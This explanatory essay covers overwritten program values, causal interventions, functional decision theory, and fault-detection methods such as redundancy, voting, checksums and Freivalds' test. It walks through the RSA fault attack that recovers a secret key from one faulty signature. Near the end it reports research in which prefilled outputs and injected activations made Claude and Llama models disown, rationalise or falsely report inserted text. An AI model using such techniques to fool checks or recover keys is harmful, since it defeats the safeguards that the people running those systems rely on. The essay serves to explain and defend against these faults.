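# Redundant recomputation and overwritten values in programs: can a function's output be supposed different?

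## What does it mean to overwrite a value in a running program?

A running program keeps values in memory, and its own code normally produces them. Overwriting a value means setting it directly instead of using the one the code would produce. A programmer can do this on purpose with a debugging tool, and a faulty chip can do it by accident. The new value may then conflict with a check, which is anything that recomputes or verifies the value, whether it is part of the same program, another program, or a reasoner. Engineers use such conflicts to detect faults.

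A similar clash arises in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Some decision theorists would have an agent treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function, suppose that the function returns each possible action in turn, and pick the one with the best results. But the function returns only one of those actions, so the other suppositions are false in the way that "6 × 7 is 43" is false, and anyone able to compute the function can find that out. It is an open question whether such suppositions make sense and how closely they resemble changing a number in a computer's memory.

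### A run as a sequence of values

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, treats the execution of a program as a series of states. A state consists of the program's variables (named places in memory) and their current values, and each state brings about the next. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, describes a run similarly. The variables' initial values are the input, the program changes them until it halts, and their final values are the output. In a deterministic program, which involves no chance, the code and the earlier values together fix every later value.

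Zeller wanted to find the causes of crashes. The main example was GCC, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), which crashed on one file but worked on the same file without the characters "+1.0". A debugger can pause the working run, set some variables to the values they had in the crashing run, and let the program resume. The code after the pause is the same each time, and only the values it works on differ. If the program now crashes, the cause lies among the altered variables. With two variables altered, GCC still finished normally. A third variable held a memory address, and copying it across would crash the compiler at once, because an address from one run has little meaning in another.

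Researchers who study causation call a change of this sort an intervention. To intervene on a variable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), is to set its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the causes of every other variable alone. The entry's example is a gas grill with three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
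- meat cooked = flame × meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene and set the flame to low, we replace the second equation with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the intervention changes the flame's effects and not its causes.

Striking out the overwritten variable's equation keeps the result consistent. Balke and Pearl (1995) show this with a firing squad in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*. Bob, a rifleman, fires if and only if the captain gives the signal (B = C), and the prisoner dies if Bob fires or the captain signals, since there are other riflemen (T = B or C). Suppose Bob fired and the prisoner is dead. To find out whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob had not fired, one first infers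 from Bob's shot that the captain signalled, so C = 1. One then replaces B = C with B = 0, keeps C = 1, and solves the remaining equation. This gives T = 1, so the prisoner would have died anyway. If B = C had stayed in force, it would have been contradictory for the captain to signal and Bob to hold fire, but with that equation removed, the combination is unusual but consistent.

### Setting 6 × 7 to 43

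Consider a program that computes the same product in two ways.

```
1   a := 6 × 7
2   b := 0
3   repeat six times:  b := b + 7
4   if a ≠ b then sound the alarm
```

When the program runs without interference, line 1 stores 42 in `a` and line 3 raises `b` to 42 in steps of 7. Line 4 compares 42 with 42, and the alarm doesn't sound. If we pause the program after line 1, overwrite `a` with 43, and let the program resume, `b` still reaches 42 because lines 2 and 3 don't use `a`. Line 4 then compares 43 with 42, and the alarm sounds.

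This run breaks no law of logic. The intervention cancelled the effect of line 1 on one occasion, so nothing in the altered run implies that `a` is 42, just as nothing in the altered firing squad implies that Bob fired. A computer's memory can contain 43 in the cell for `a` and 42 in the cell for `b` without contradiction. A single flipped bit could produce this state, since 42 is 101010 in binary and 43 is 101011.

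Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) report in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* that tests across hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of processors that returned wrong results without any error message. On one of these processors, core 59 computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 every time, instead of 156, though it correctly computed 142 for 1.1^52. The engineers discovered the fault because files were missing from a database. The software had computed their sizes as 0 and so never wrote them out. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, cites recent reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba that such errors still occur in their working systems.

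A local overwrite changes the result of one run of a function, at one place and time. Core 59 in effect produced a long series of local overwrites, but the value of 1.1 to the power 53 did not change, and a healthy core would have returned it.

Suppose instead that 6 × 7 *is* 43, as a fact about multiplication itself rather than about a particular machine. This supposition is a function-wide overwrite, which changes the function's output wherever anything computes it. Line 1 should then presumably return 43. What should line 3 return?

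Adding 7 six times is a way of computing 6 × 7. If the supposition extends to this repeated addition, `b` ends at 43 and the alarm does not sound. But then one of the six additions introduced an extra 1, and the supposition does not specify which. Perhaps 35 + 7 is now 43, or perhaps 0 + 7 is now 8 and the later additions work as usual. If the supposition does not extend to line 3, `b` ends at 42 and the alarm sounds, but then multiplying by six is no longer the same as adding six times, which is how most people learned what multiplication is. The supposition by itself does not favour either answer. In the local case, the unchanged code determined `b`. The code is unchanged here too, but the result of line 3 depends on arithmetic, which has supposedly changed.

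A programmer could try to make the supposition definite by editing the computer's multiplication routine to return 43 whenever it receives 6 and 7. Every call with those inputs would then give 43, line 3 would give 42, and the alarm would sound. But the edited routine would compute a different function, one that agrees with multiplication except at that pair of numbers. The edit affects more than one flipped bit would, since it changes the result of every such call, though it still changes only the machine and leaves multiplication the same.

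*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example that shows the difference between the two kinds of overwrite. Two calculators compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, though a cosmic ray might have struck one calculator's circuits and changed its display. That would be a local overwrite, and the other calculator would still show 7336. No accident could change the sum itself, because 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. The sum is a logical fact, meaning a truth of logic or mathematics, and so is what a given program returns on a given input.

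### Writing a value once and holding it fixed

A debugger or a flipped bit changes a value once, and the program's own code may change it again later, so the timing of the overwrite matters. If a debugger writes 43 to `a` before line 1 runs, line 1 replaces it with 42 and the overwrite has no effect.

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, define intervention on a program more strictly, as setting chosen variables to chosen values and then running the program while ignoring every later attempt to write to those variables. They want to use simulation programs, which model how a situation unfolds, to evaluate sentences of the form "if this were so, that would be so". Icard spells out the intervention as a rewriting of the code. New instructions at the beginning set the values, and a test before each original instruction checks whether the current memory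 cell belongs to one of the chosen variables. If it does, the program carries out the instruction but leaves the cell's content unchanged. The result is an ordinary program that any computer could run.

In the 6 × 7 program, holding `a` at 43 has the same effect as writing 43 after line 1: the multiplication runs, its result is lost, and the alarm sounds. The effects differ if we add a fifth line that sends the program back to line 1 whenever `a` and `b` are unequal. If 43 is written only once, the alarm sounds, the second pass stores 42 in `a`, and the program halts with the right answer. If `a` is held at 43, the values are unequal after every pass, so the program never halts. Ibeling and Icard count "if `a` were 43, then X" as true when X holds at the end of every run that halts. This has the odd consequence that when no run halts, the statement is true for any X.

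Fixing a value from the start can change what a program does, even if the program would have reached that value anyway. Ibeling and Icard imagine that Alf is in trouble and has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who each want to help unless the other is already helping. Each looks once, sees nobody helping, prepares, and sets off without looking again. So if Alf were in trouble, both would go. But if we also fix from the start that Bea is going, Cam sees her and stays at home. This cannot happen in the usual equation-based models, where if setting A makes both B and C true, setting A and B together must still make C true. The rule fails for programs because their steps run in order, and a value that normally appears at the end can disrupt earlier steps if it is present from the start. Attaching a time to every variable ("Bea is going at the first moment") could restore the rule. Ibeling and Icard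 think always requiring this is too strict, and people do leave times unstated when they talk this way.

Holding `a` fixed for a whole run sets the contents of just one memory cell, so it still isn't a function-wide overwrite. Line 3 continues to add sevens and produce 42. A program can even detect that one of its variables is held by trying to change it and checking the result.

### Why suppose a different output at all?

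The need for function-wide overwrites comes from decision theory; engineers have little use for supposing that 6 × 7 is 43. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, explains the need with a deterministic decision procedure inside a deterministic environment, such as an algorithm acting in a virtual world. The procedure will select exactly one action. To select well, it must compare that action with the others, so it must attach some meaning to what would happen if it selected an action that it will not in fact select. An obvious way to do this is to overwrite the action. In many everyday choices it makes no difference whether the overwrite is local or function-wide, but it does in two standard problems in decision theory.

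One is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor, which is a reliable process for working out the agent's choice in advance, has already made its prediction. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs as follows.

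| | Prediction: opaque box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The other is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, two deterministic agents with the same code play once without communicating, and each knows the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

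According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected consequences, counting only what the act would cause. In the theory's graphical form, the agent intervenes on the variable for its own act and leaves everything the act does not cause unchanged. According to functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should choose as if selecting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. When the agent supposes a different output, the supposed behaviour of a twin or a predictor changes to match.

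The two theories disagree on both problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who follows causal decision theory assigns the twin's cooperation a probability *p* that doesn't depend on the agent's own choice. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, which is always 1 more, so both twins defect and each gets 1. An agent who follows FDT cooperates, because it gets 2 if its decision function returns "cooperate" in both places and only 1 if the function returns "defect" in both. In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box yields an expected $990,000 and taking both yields $11,000, so they recommend taking one. Such conflicts can also arise when the predictor is far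 from perfect. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can foresee its move with 90% accuracy.

Philosophers have not settled which answer is right. Defenders of causal decision theory grant that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational choices. Even someone who collected the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

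Causal decision theory uses only a local overwrite. Yudkowsky and Soares describe its followers as intervening on a token, this particular act, and followers of FDT as intervening on the type. Like the 43 in `a`, the local overwrite has the advantage of describing something that could physically happen, since two identical programs would give different answers if a bit flipped in one of them. The objection is that this is the wrong situation to consider, because an agent deciding whether to cooperate is not wondering what would happen if its hardware failed. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the causal decision theorist imagines a predictor known to be perfect going wrong at exactly the moment of choice.

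FDT avoids that complaint but faces the difficulty of line 3. If a decision function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of how to suppose otherwise is their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Soares and Fallenstein are less sure. They ask which laws of logic would be violated if an algorithm returned something other than what it returns, and how the violation would affect other algorithms and logical statements. They add that it is unclear whether these questions are meaningful.

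## How can a program discover that one of its values was overwritten?

A memory cell that contains 43 looks the same whether the program's own code or a stray particle put the number there. A program containing only the line `a := 6 × 7` therefore can't detect a change to `a`. It needs another value to compare `a` with. In the earlier example this was `b`, which the program computed by repeated addition, and the alarm sounded because the overwrite changed `a` but not `b`.

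Engineers have found many ways to get a second value to compare with the suspect one. The program can repeat the computation, keep a summary of the data, work backwards from the output to the input, or use a mathematical law that relates the suspect value to others.

### Computing the value twice

In a lockstep system, two processors receive the same inputs and run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. If one processor produces 43 and the other 42, the circuit signals an error. Some designs run one processor slightly behind the other so that a voltage spike affects them at different points in the computation and is less likely to produce the same wrong value in both.

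Reis, Chang and colleagues argue that extra hardware of this kind costs too much for most systems, but software can do a similar job. Oh, Shirvani and McCluskey (2002), in *Error detection by duplicated instructions in super-scalar processors*, describe a technique called EDDI, in which the compiler adds a second copy of a program's instructions. The copies use separate variables and registers, which are small storage cells in the processor. Suppose a program multiplies 6 by 7, adds 8 and stores the result. With the duplicates added, it looks roughly like this, where `r` marks the original registers and `s` the extra ones.

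```
1   r1 := 6 × 7
2   s1 := 6 × 7
3   r2 := r1 + 8
4   s2 := s1 + 8
5   if r2 ≠ s2 then jump to the error handler
6   store r2 in memory
```

If a bit flips after line 1 and `r1` becomes 43, then `r2` becomes 51 while `s2` becomes 50, and line 5 stops the program before 51 reaches memory. Line 2 has to multiply again instead of copying `r1`. If it were `s1 := r1`, an overwrite between lines 1 and 2 would put 43 in both `r1` and `s1`, and line 5 would not stop the program.

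Oh and colleagues compare the registers only before each store to memory and each conditional branch, an instruction that determines which part of the program runs next. Until then, a wrong value stays in the registers and does no harm. An error in `r1` also carries over into `r2`, so one comparison covers both. If `r1` changes only after line 3, when no later instruction reads it, line 5 compares 50 with 50 and the program correctly continues. The researchers used the technique on a small satellite that carried an ordinary commercial motherboard.

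Doubling the number of instructions need not double the running time, because modern processors can carry out several instructions at once and most programs leave some of that capacity idle. *SWIFT* (Reis, Chang and colleagues, 2005) uses this idle capacity to run the duplicate instructions.

### Voting among three or more

When the two registers compared at line 5 hold 51 and 50, at least one value is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. The result would be the same whether an overwrite changed a correct 50 to 51 or a correct 51 to 50. Sailors had a rule for the same problem, which was to take one chronometer or three to sea, but never two. A computer with two copies can stop, or return to an earlier state and try again, but it can't pick the right value and continue.

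A program can discover an overwritten value by comparing three copies of it. In triple modular redundancy, three units perform the same computation and a voter passes on the majority result. If the units produce 43, 42 and 42, the voter outputs 42, so the rest of the system never receives the wrong number. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO worked this way in the 1950s.

A voter can also work bit by bit, and output a 1 in each position where at least two of the three inputs have a 1. This sometimes gives the right answer even when all three copies disagree. Suppose one copy of 42 has become 43 and another has become 46:

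| Unit | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 101011 |
| B | 46 | 101110 |
| C | 42 | 101010 |
| Voter's output | 42 | 101010 |

The bitwise voter succeeds here because the two errors are in different positions, so at least two of the three bits at each position are correct. A voter that compared whole numbers would find no majority.

If each unit is right with probability *R* and the units fail independently, the chance that at least two are right is

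*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

For *R* = 0.9 this is 0.972, so voting cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting doesn't help at *R* = 0.5, and below that the majority is wrong more often than a single unit. The voter can also fail, and if it works with probability 0.99, the system's chance of a correct output falls to about 0.962. Designers usually accept this because a voter is much simpler than the units it compares. The computer in the Saturn launch vehicles had three voters at each stage, one for each copy of the next stage.

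A bug in a program makes every copy of it return the same wrong answer. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in 1977 to deal with this. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, without contacting each other and using different algorithms and programming languages, and the system compares the results. For 6 × 7, one team might use the processor's multiplication instruction. Another might add 7 six times, and a third might double 7 to get 14, double again to get 28, and add 14 and 28. If the second team's loop mistakenly stops after five rounds, the versions return 42, 35 and 42, and the system chooses 42 by majority vote.

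The specification must also state which values to compare, when to compare them during the run, and how close two answers must be to count as the same. Two correct programs may compute one third as 0.3333 and 0.33333, and a voter that required exact equality would treat the difference as a fault. The method also relies on the teams making different mistakes, an assumption that did not hold up well when researchers tested it in the 1980s.

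### Keeping a sum

A program can often detect that data has changed by storing a short summary of it, which takes less memory than a second copy. For example, the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5 add up to 54, and the program stores this sum with them as a checksum. Later it adds the numbers again. If the 7 has become 9, the new sum is 56, which doesn't match the stored 54. The mismatch doesn't show which value changed. If only one did, either one of the four numbers is now 2 too high or the checksum is 2 too low.

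A checksum detects only changes made after the program computes it. If a faulty processor had computed 9 instead of 7, the program would have stored 56 as the checksum, and the sums would still match. To detect errors in the computation itself, the program has to carry the sum through the computation along with the data. In *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, Huang and Abraham (1984) showed how to do this for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

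To multiply two matrices A and B, one takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies the numbers in pairs, and adds the results. Each combination of row and column gives one entry of the product.

```
A =  1 2      B =  5 1      AB =   9  7
     3 1           2 3            17  6
```

The 17, for example, is 3 × 5 + 1 × 2. Huang and Abraham add a row to A that contains the sum of each column, and a column to B that contains the sum of each row. They then multiply the enlarged matrices in the usual way.

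```
1 2                      9   7 | 16
3 1    ×   5 1 | 6   =  17   6 | 23
---        2 3 | 5      -------+---
4 3                     26  13 | 39
```

The product already includes its own sums. The multiplication computes the 26 in the bottom row as 4 × 5 + 3 × 2, without using the 9 or the 17 above it. The 26 still equals 9 + 17 because adding two rows of A and then multiplying by B gives the same result as multiplying first and then adding.

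If the 17 changes to 19, the second row adds up to 25 instead of 23, and the first column to 28 instead of 26. The wrong entry must be where that row and column cross. Both sums are 2 too high, so the program subtracts 2 and recovers 17. Row and column sums together can locate and correct an error that a plain checksum could only detect.

The sums add little data to a large matrix. A product with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 entries, and the sums bring it to 10,201, an increase of 2%. Three full copies would add 200%. However, the method works only for certain operations. Huang and Abraham prove that the sums are preserved by matrix addition, transposition, multiplication by a number, and the standard way of splitting a matrix into two triangular ones. They also have to spread the work over many processors, so that a single faulty one spoils only a few entries. Computers round off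 fractions, so two ways of computing the same sum can give slightly different results without any fault. The program has to tolerate small differences, and a large rounding error will sometimes set off a false alarm. Huang and Abraham would often rather have the alarm than an inaccurate result.

They also prove that any two different tables with correct sums differ in at least four places. Changing the 17 to 19 while keeping every sum correct therefore requires at least three other changes, for instance 23 to 25, 26 to 28 and 39 to 41. An overwrite is consistent if no check can derive a conflicting value afterward. These four changes are not a consistent overwrite, because anyone who still has A and B can compute 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 and get 17.

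### Working backwards from the answer

Children learn to check a subtraction by adding. If 50 − 8 is 42, then 42 + 8 must be 50. If the 42 has turned into 43, the addition gives 51. Checking a result by reversing the calculation helps most when the reverse is easier than the original.

Sorting is less simple, because the program has to show that the output contains the same numbers as the input. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article about programs that justify their own results, solves this by having the sorting program produce a certificate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses a list of positions for this purpose. If the input is 30, 12, 21, the output is 12, 21, 30 and the certificate is 2, 3, 1, since the output's numbers came from the second, third and first places of the input. A separate validator then checks that

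- the output is in order,
- each number in it matches the input at the recorded position, and
- no position occurs twice.

If the 21 in the output becomes 22, the list is still in order, but the 22 doesn't match the 21 in the third place of the input. If the 21 becomes 12 and the certificate becomes 2, 2, 1, the list is in order and every number matches, but position 2 occurs twice. The validator reads through the lists once for each test, and it works for any sorting program because the tests depend only on what it means to sort. It is also short enough for a person to prove correct with the help of software. The user can then trust this particular result from a long program that nobody has verified. Manuel Blum and colleagues began publishing on checkers of this kind in 1988.

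In cryptography, the check can matter for another reason. An RSA signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute from a message, but that anyone can check with a public key. Real keys use primes with well over a hundred digits, but 7 and 11 can illustrate the procedure. Their product, 77, is the public modulus. In this example, the public exponent is 7 and the secret exponent is 13. To sign the message 2, the key holder computes 2¹³ = 8192 and keeps the remainder after division by 77, which is 30. To check the signature, anyone can raise 30 to the 7th power and divide by 77. The remainder is 2, the original message.

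Most implementations compute the signature in two halves to save time. Here the halves are the remainders of 2¹³ after division by 7 and by 11, which are 2 and 8. The only number below 77 that leaves both remainders is 30, so 30 is the signature. With large primes, each half needs half as many multiplications as the direct method, and each multiplication takes a quarter of the time because the numbers are half as long. The two halves together therefore take a quarter of the time.

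Suppose a fault overwrites the half modulo 11, changing 8 to 9. The program then combines 2 and 9 into the signature 9. It checks this signature by computing 9⁷ = 4,782,969, which leaves a remainder of 37 after division by 77. The remainder should equal the message, 2, so the signature is wrong. The program can detect this without recomputing either half or using secret information.

If the program skips this check and sends out the faulty signature, it gives away the secret key. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, an expanded version of their paper from 1997, explain how. Someone who has both the correct and the faulty signature for a message can subtract one from the other. The result is 30 − 9 = 21, and the greatest common divisor of 21 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. Arjen Lenstra then noticed that the faulty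 signature and the message are enough. The check gave 37 where it should have given 2, and

gcd(37 − 2, 77) = gcd(35, 77) = 7.

This works because the half modulo 7 was correct, so 37 and 2 leave the same remainder after division by 7, and their difference is a multiple of 7. The half modulo 11 was wrong, so the difference is not a multiple of 11. Finding a greatest common divisor is quick even for enormous numbers, whereas the security of RSA depends on nobody being able to factor the modulus directly. Once the attacker has 7, they can divide 77 by it to get 11, then easily compute a secret exponent from the two primes and sign anything.

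Boneh and colleagues therefore recommend checking every signature before it leaves the device, especially at a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of others. One bad signature there could let an attacker issue fake certificates. Checking takes little computation if the public exponent is small, such as 3. For larger exponents, they describe a method by Adi Shamir that multiplies the divisor in each half of the computation by the same small random number *r*. With *r* = 5, the program divides 2¹³ by 7 × 5 = 35 and by 11 × 5 = 55, and gets the remainders 2 and 52. Both come from the same power of 2, so they must leave the same remainder when divided by 5, which here is 2. If 52 changes to 53, it leaves 3, and the program detects the fault. The program would miss a change to 42, which also leaves 2, but a random wrong value has only about a one in *r* chance of leaving the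 right remainder, and *r* might be a 32-bit number, in the billions.

Checking a computation's output against its input doesn't reveal an error if the input has changed. Boneh and colleagues consider devices that prove their owner's identity by answering a challenge. If a bit flips in a stored number while the device waits for the challenge, the device correctly computes its answer from the wrong number. Repeating the computation would give the same answer. They recommend storing extra bits that detect errors in the number, which serve the same purpose as the checksum of 54.

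### Using laws that connect several values

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product without stored sums. Given A, B and a supposed product C, the program fills a column *r* with random 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. By the associative law, A(B*r*) equals (AB)*r*, so the two results must match if C is AB. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the school method of multiplying A by B takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, while Freivalds' test takes about three million because it multiplies a matrix by a single column three times.

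The test can detect the change that the row and column sums did not reveal, where 17 became 19 and somebody adjusted the sums to match. With two entries, *r* has four possible values.

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r*, with 19 in place of 17 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (0, 1) | (7, 6) | (7, 6) | match |
| (1, 0) | (9, 17) | (9, 19) | conflict |
| (1, 1) | (16, 23) | (16, 25) | conflict |

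At least half the choices of *r* expose the error, whatever the size of the matrices and however C is wrong. The test passes only if D*r* is all zeros, where D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry *d*, say in column *j*. If the other entries of *r* stay fixed, switching the *j*th from 0 to 1 changes the result in *d*'s row by *d*, so that result can't be zero both times. At least one of the two choices therefore reveals the error, and a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/2.

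A correct product always passes, so a single failure proves that the product is wrong. If the test is repeated *k* times with fresh random choices, a wrong product passes every time with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ, less than one in a million for *k* = 20. The algorithms lecture notes *INF 554 Lecture 1* (2014) describe a hundred repetitions as acceptable in practice and point out that a computer error caused by cosmic rays is more likely than a wrong product passing that many tests. Choosing the entries of *r* from more than two numbers also makes a missed error less likely. The course notes *CSE525* show that if the arithmetic is modulo a prime *d* and the entries range from 0 to *d* − 1, a wrong product passes a single test with a probability of at most 1/*d*.

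Huang and Abraham's row sums are the same test with *r* fixed at (1, 1). The row sums of B are 6 and 5, and multiplying A by them gives 16 and 23, as in the last line of the table. But a fixed *r* always misses the same errors. For example, if 17 becomes 19 and 6 becomes 4, the row still adds up to 23, and only the column sums reveal the error. With a random *r*, nobody can know in advance which errors a particular run will miss.

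All of these checks examine one result at a time. But the edited multiplication routine described earlier returns 43 whenever it receives 6 and 7, so running it three times and voting still gives 43, even if each run uses a different healthy processor. A second program written for comparison might contain the same mistake. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to test a program using only its own outputs for different inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their results.

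Let *f*(*x*) be 7 times *x*. Multiplication obeys the law

*f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*),

so the routine's answer for 6 should be the sum of its answers for 2 and 4. It returns 14 and 28, which make 42, but for 6 it returns 43. The tester doesn't need to know the right value of 6 × 7 to find the conflict, and on its own the conflict doesn't show which of the three answers is wrong.

The tester picks *x* and *y* at random and keeps the numbers within a fixed range. With a range of 0 to 15, it subtracts 16 from any sum of 16 or more and adds 16 × 7 = 112 to the routine's answer to compensate. For 12 and 10, the sum is 22, which becomes 6. The routine returns 84 for 12 and 70 for 10, which total 154, but it returns 43 for 6, and 43 + 112 is 155. About one pair in six reveals the error in this small range, so twenty random pairs would miss it about 2.5% of the time.

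For numbers of realistic size, a single wrong product is much harder to find, and the test gives only a statistical guarantee. Warmbrand gives a version for whole-number multiplication that, with high probability, passes any program that is wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails any program that is wrong on 1 in 16 or more. Between those rates, it may pass or fail the program. It needs about 6,100 random trials to keep the probability of a wrong verdict below 1%. The tester must also run faster than any correct program for the function could, which guarantees that it isn't computing the function again and risking the same mistake.

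Once a program has passed, the same law can correct its remaining errors. To find 6 × 7, the corrector splits 6 at random, for example into 13 and 9 (whose sum, 22, again becomes 6), and computes 91 + 63 − 112 = 42. Of the sixteen possible splits, only 6 + 0 and 0 + 6 use the routine's wrong answer for 6 × 7 and give 43. The other fourteen give 42. The corrector tries many splits and returns the most common answer, so the votes come from different calculations rather than copies of one. Warmbrand's full version splits both factors, so each vote takes four calls to the program. If each call is wrong with a probability of at most 1/16, all four are right at least three quarters of the time, and 55 votes bring the chance of a wrong final answer below 1%.

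One law may not be enough to identify the right function. Suppose a program should return the remainder of a number after division by 10, but instead returns the remainder of twice the number. It returns 6 for 13, 8 for 4, and 4 for 17. These answers obey the addition law, since 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4, and so do all its other answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore add a second test, which requires the remainder to go up by 1 when the input goes up by 1, returning to 0 after 9. The program fails this test because it returns 6 for 13 but 8 for 14.

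Laws like these give a program several routes to the same value. It can reach 42 as 6 × 7, 14 + 28, 50 − 8 or 154 − 112, and an overwrite that affects one route leaves the others unchanged. Changing other answers to match the 43 creates new contradictions. If the routine returned 29 for 4 × 7, then 14 + 29 would make 43, as the addition law requires, but the same law makes 4 × 7 equal to 2 × 7 + 2 × 7, which is 28. No whole-number answers can make 43 fit the law, because the law makes 6 × 7 six times the routine's answer for 1 × 7, and 43 is not a multiple of 6.

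## When does an overwritten value go unnoticed?

In the earlier 6 × 7 program, overwriting `a` with 43 after line 1 sets off the alarm.

```
1   a := 6 × 7
2   b := 0
3   repeat six times:  b := b + 7
4   if a ≠ b then sound the alarm
```

The 43 can pass only if the overwrite happens where line 4 can't catch it or if something else changes along with `a`.

### Values that no check covers

The easiest way to avoid triggering the alarm is to change `a` after the comparison. Suppose a fifth line prints `a`. If 43 replaces 42 after line 4 has compared the two values but before line 5 runs, that single change makes the program print 43 without triggering the alarm. Programs with duplicated instructions have the same weakness because they compare two registers and then store one of them, and a bit can flip in between. Moving the comparison closer to the store shortens that interval but doesn't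 eliminate it.

Other values go wrong unnoticed because nobody thought to compare them. Algirdas Avizienis, the co-inventor of N-version programming, took part in a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that produced six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The system compared intermediate results at fixed points and could repair a faulty version with values from the others. But some programmers had added variables that the specification didn't mention. The system didn't compare or repair these variables, and they eventually made the versions disagree. According to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the UCLA researchers named them "underground variables" and adopted a rule against them.

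### Checks that use the altered value

A check is useless if it starts from the value it should be testing, as when a program copies `a` instead of computing it again. The dependence can be harder to spot:

```
2   c := 50 − a
3   if a + c ≠ 50 then sound the alarm
```

When `a` is 43, `c` is 7, so their sum is 50. This test passes whatever value `a` has before line 2. Adding 42 and 8 does check the subtraction 50 − 8 = 42, because the 8 comes from the original problem and not from the answer.

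### Changing the input

Now let the program read its two factors from memory.

```
1   x := 6;  y := 7
2   a := x × y
3   b := 0
4   repeat x times:  b := b + y
5   if a ≠ b then sound the alarm
```

In binary, 7 is 111 and 5 is 101, so a single flipped bit after line 1 can change `y` from 7 to 5. Both routes then give 30, and the alarm doesn't sound. Every calculation in this run is correct, but it uses the wrong value of `y`. To get exactly 43, both `x` and `y` must change, because 43 is prime. If `x` is 1 and `y` is 43, line 2 gives 43, and so does line 4, which adds 43 once.

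Recomputing from the stored input can't reveal the error, as with the flipped bit in Boneh and colleagues' identification devices. Detecting it requires separate knowledge of the input, such as a person's memory of typing 6 and 7.

The same trick works on a record of how an output came about. A language model writes text piece by piece, each time computing from the text so far what is likely to come next. Anyone who controls the text can overwrite an output by inserting a word as if the model had produced it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this to several of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a certain sentence, then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey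 then added a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal values at the earlier sentence. With this kind of change, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often across 50 pairs of sentences and words, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern for a random other word reduced the denials less, and adding the right pattern after the inserted word, at the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

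Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B, an older Meta model. They asked it, for example, to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and then had it report whether someone else had supplied that beginning. On the five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the probability of a correct report was between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the model's stored values for the question with those for a question that did ask about haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, chemical elements. They also left the model's own answer alone and changed only the stored values for the question. On all eight topics tested, this could make the model report an insertion that had never happened.

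### Changing the check

One can also change line 4 instead of hiding the 43 from it. If the line becomes `if a ≠ a`, the alarm never sounds, whatever happens to `a` and `b`. This edit would work just as well if the program computed 6 × 7 in a hundred ways and sent all the results to that same comparison. Extra voters, as in the Saturn computer, guard against such an edit.

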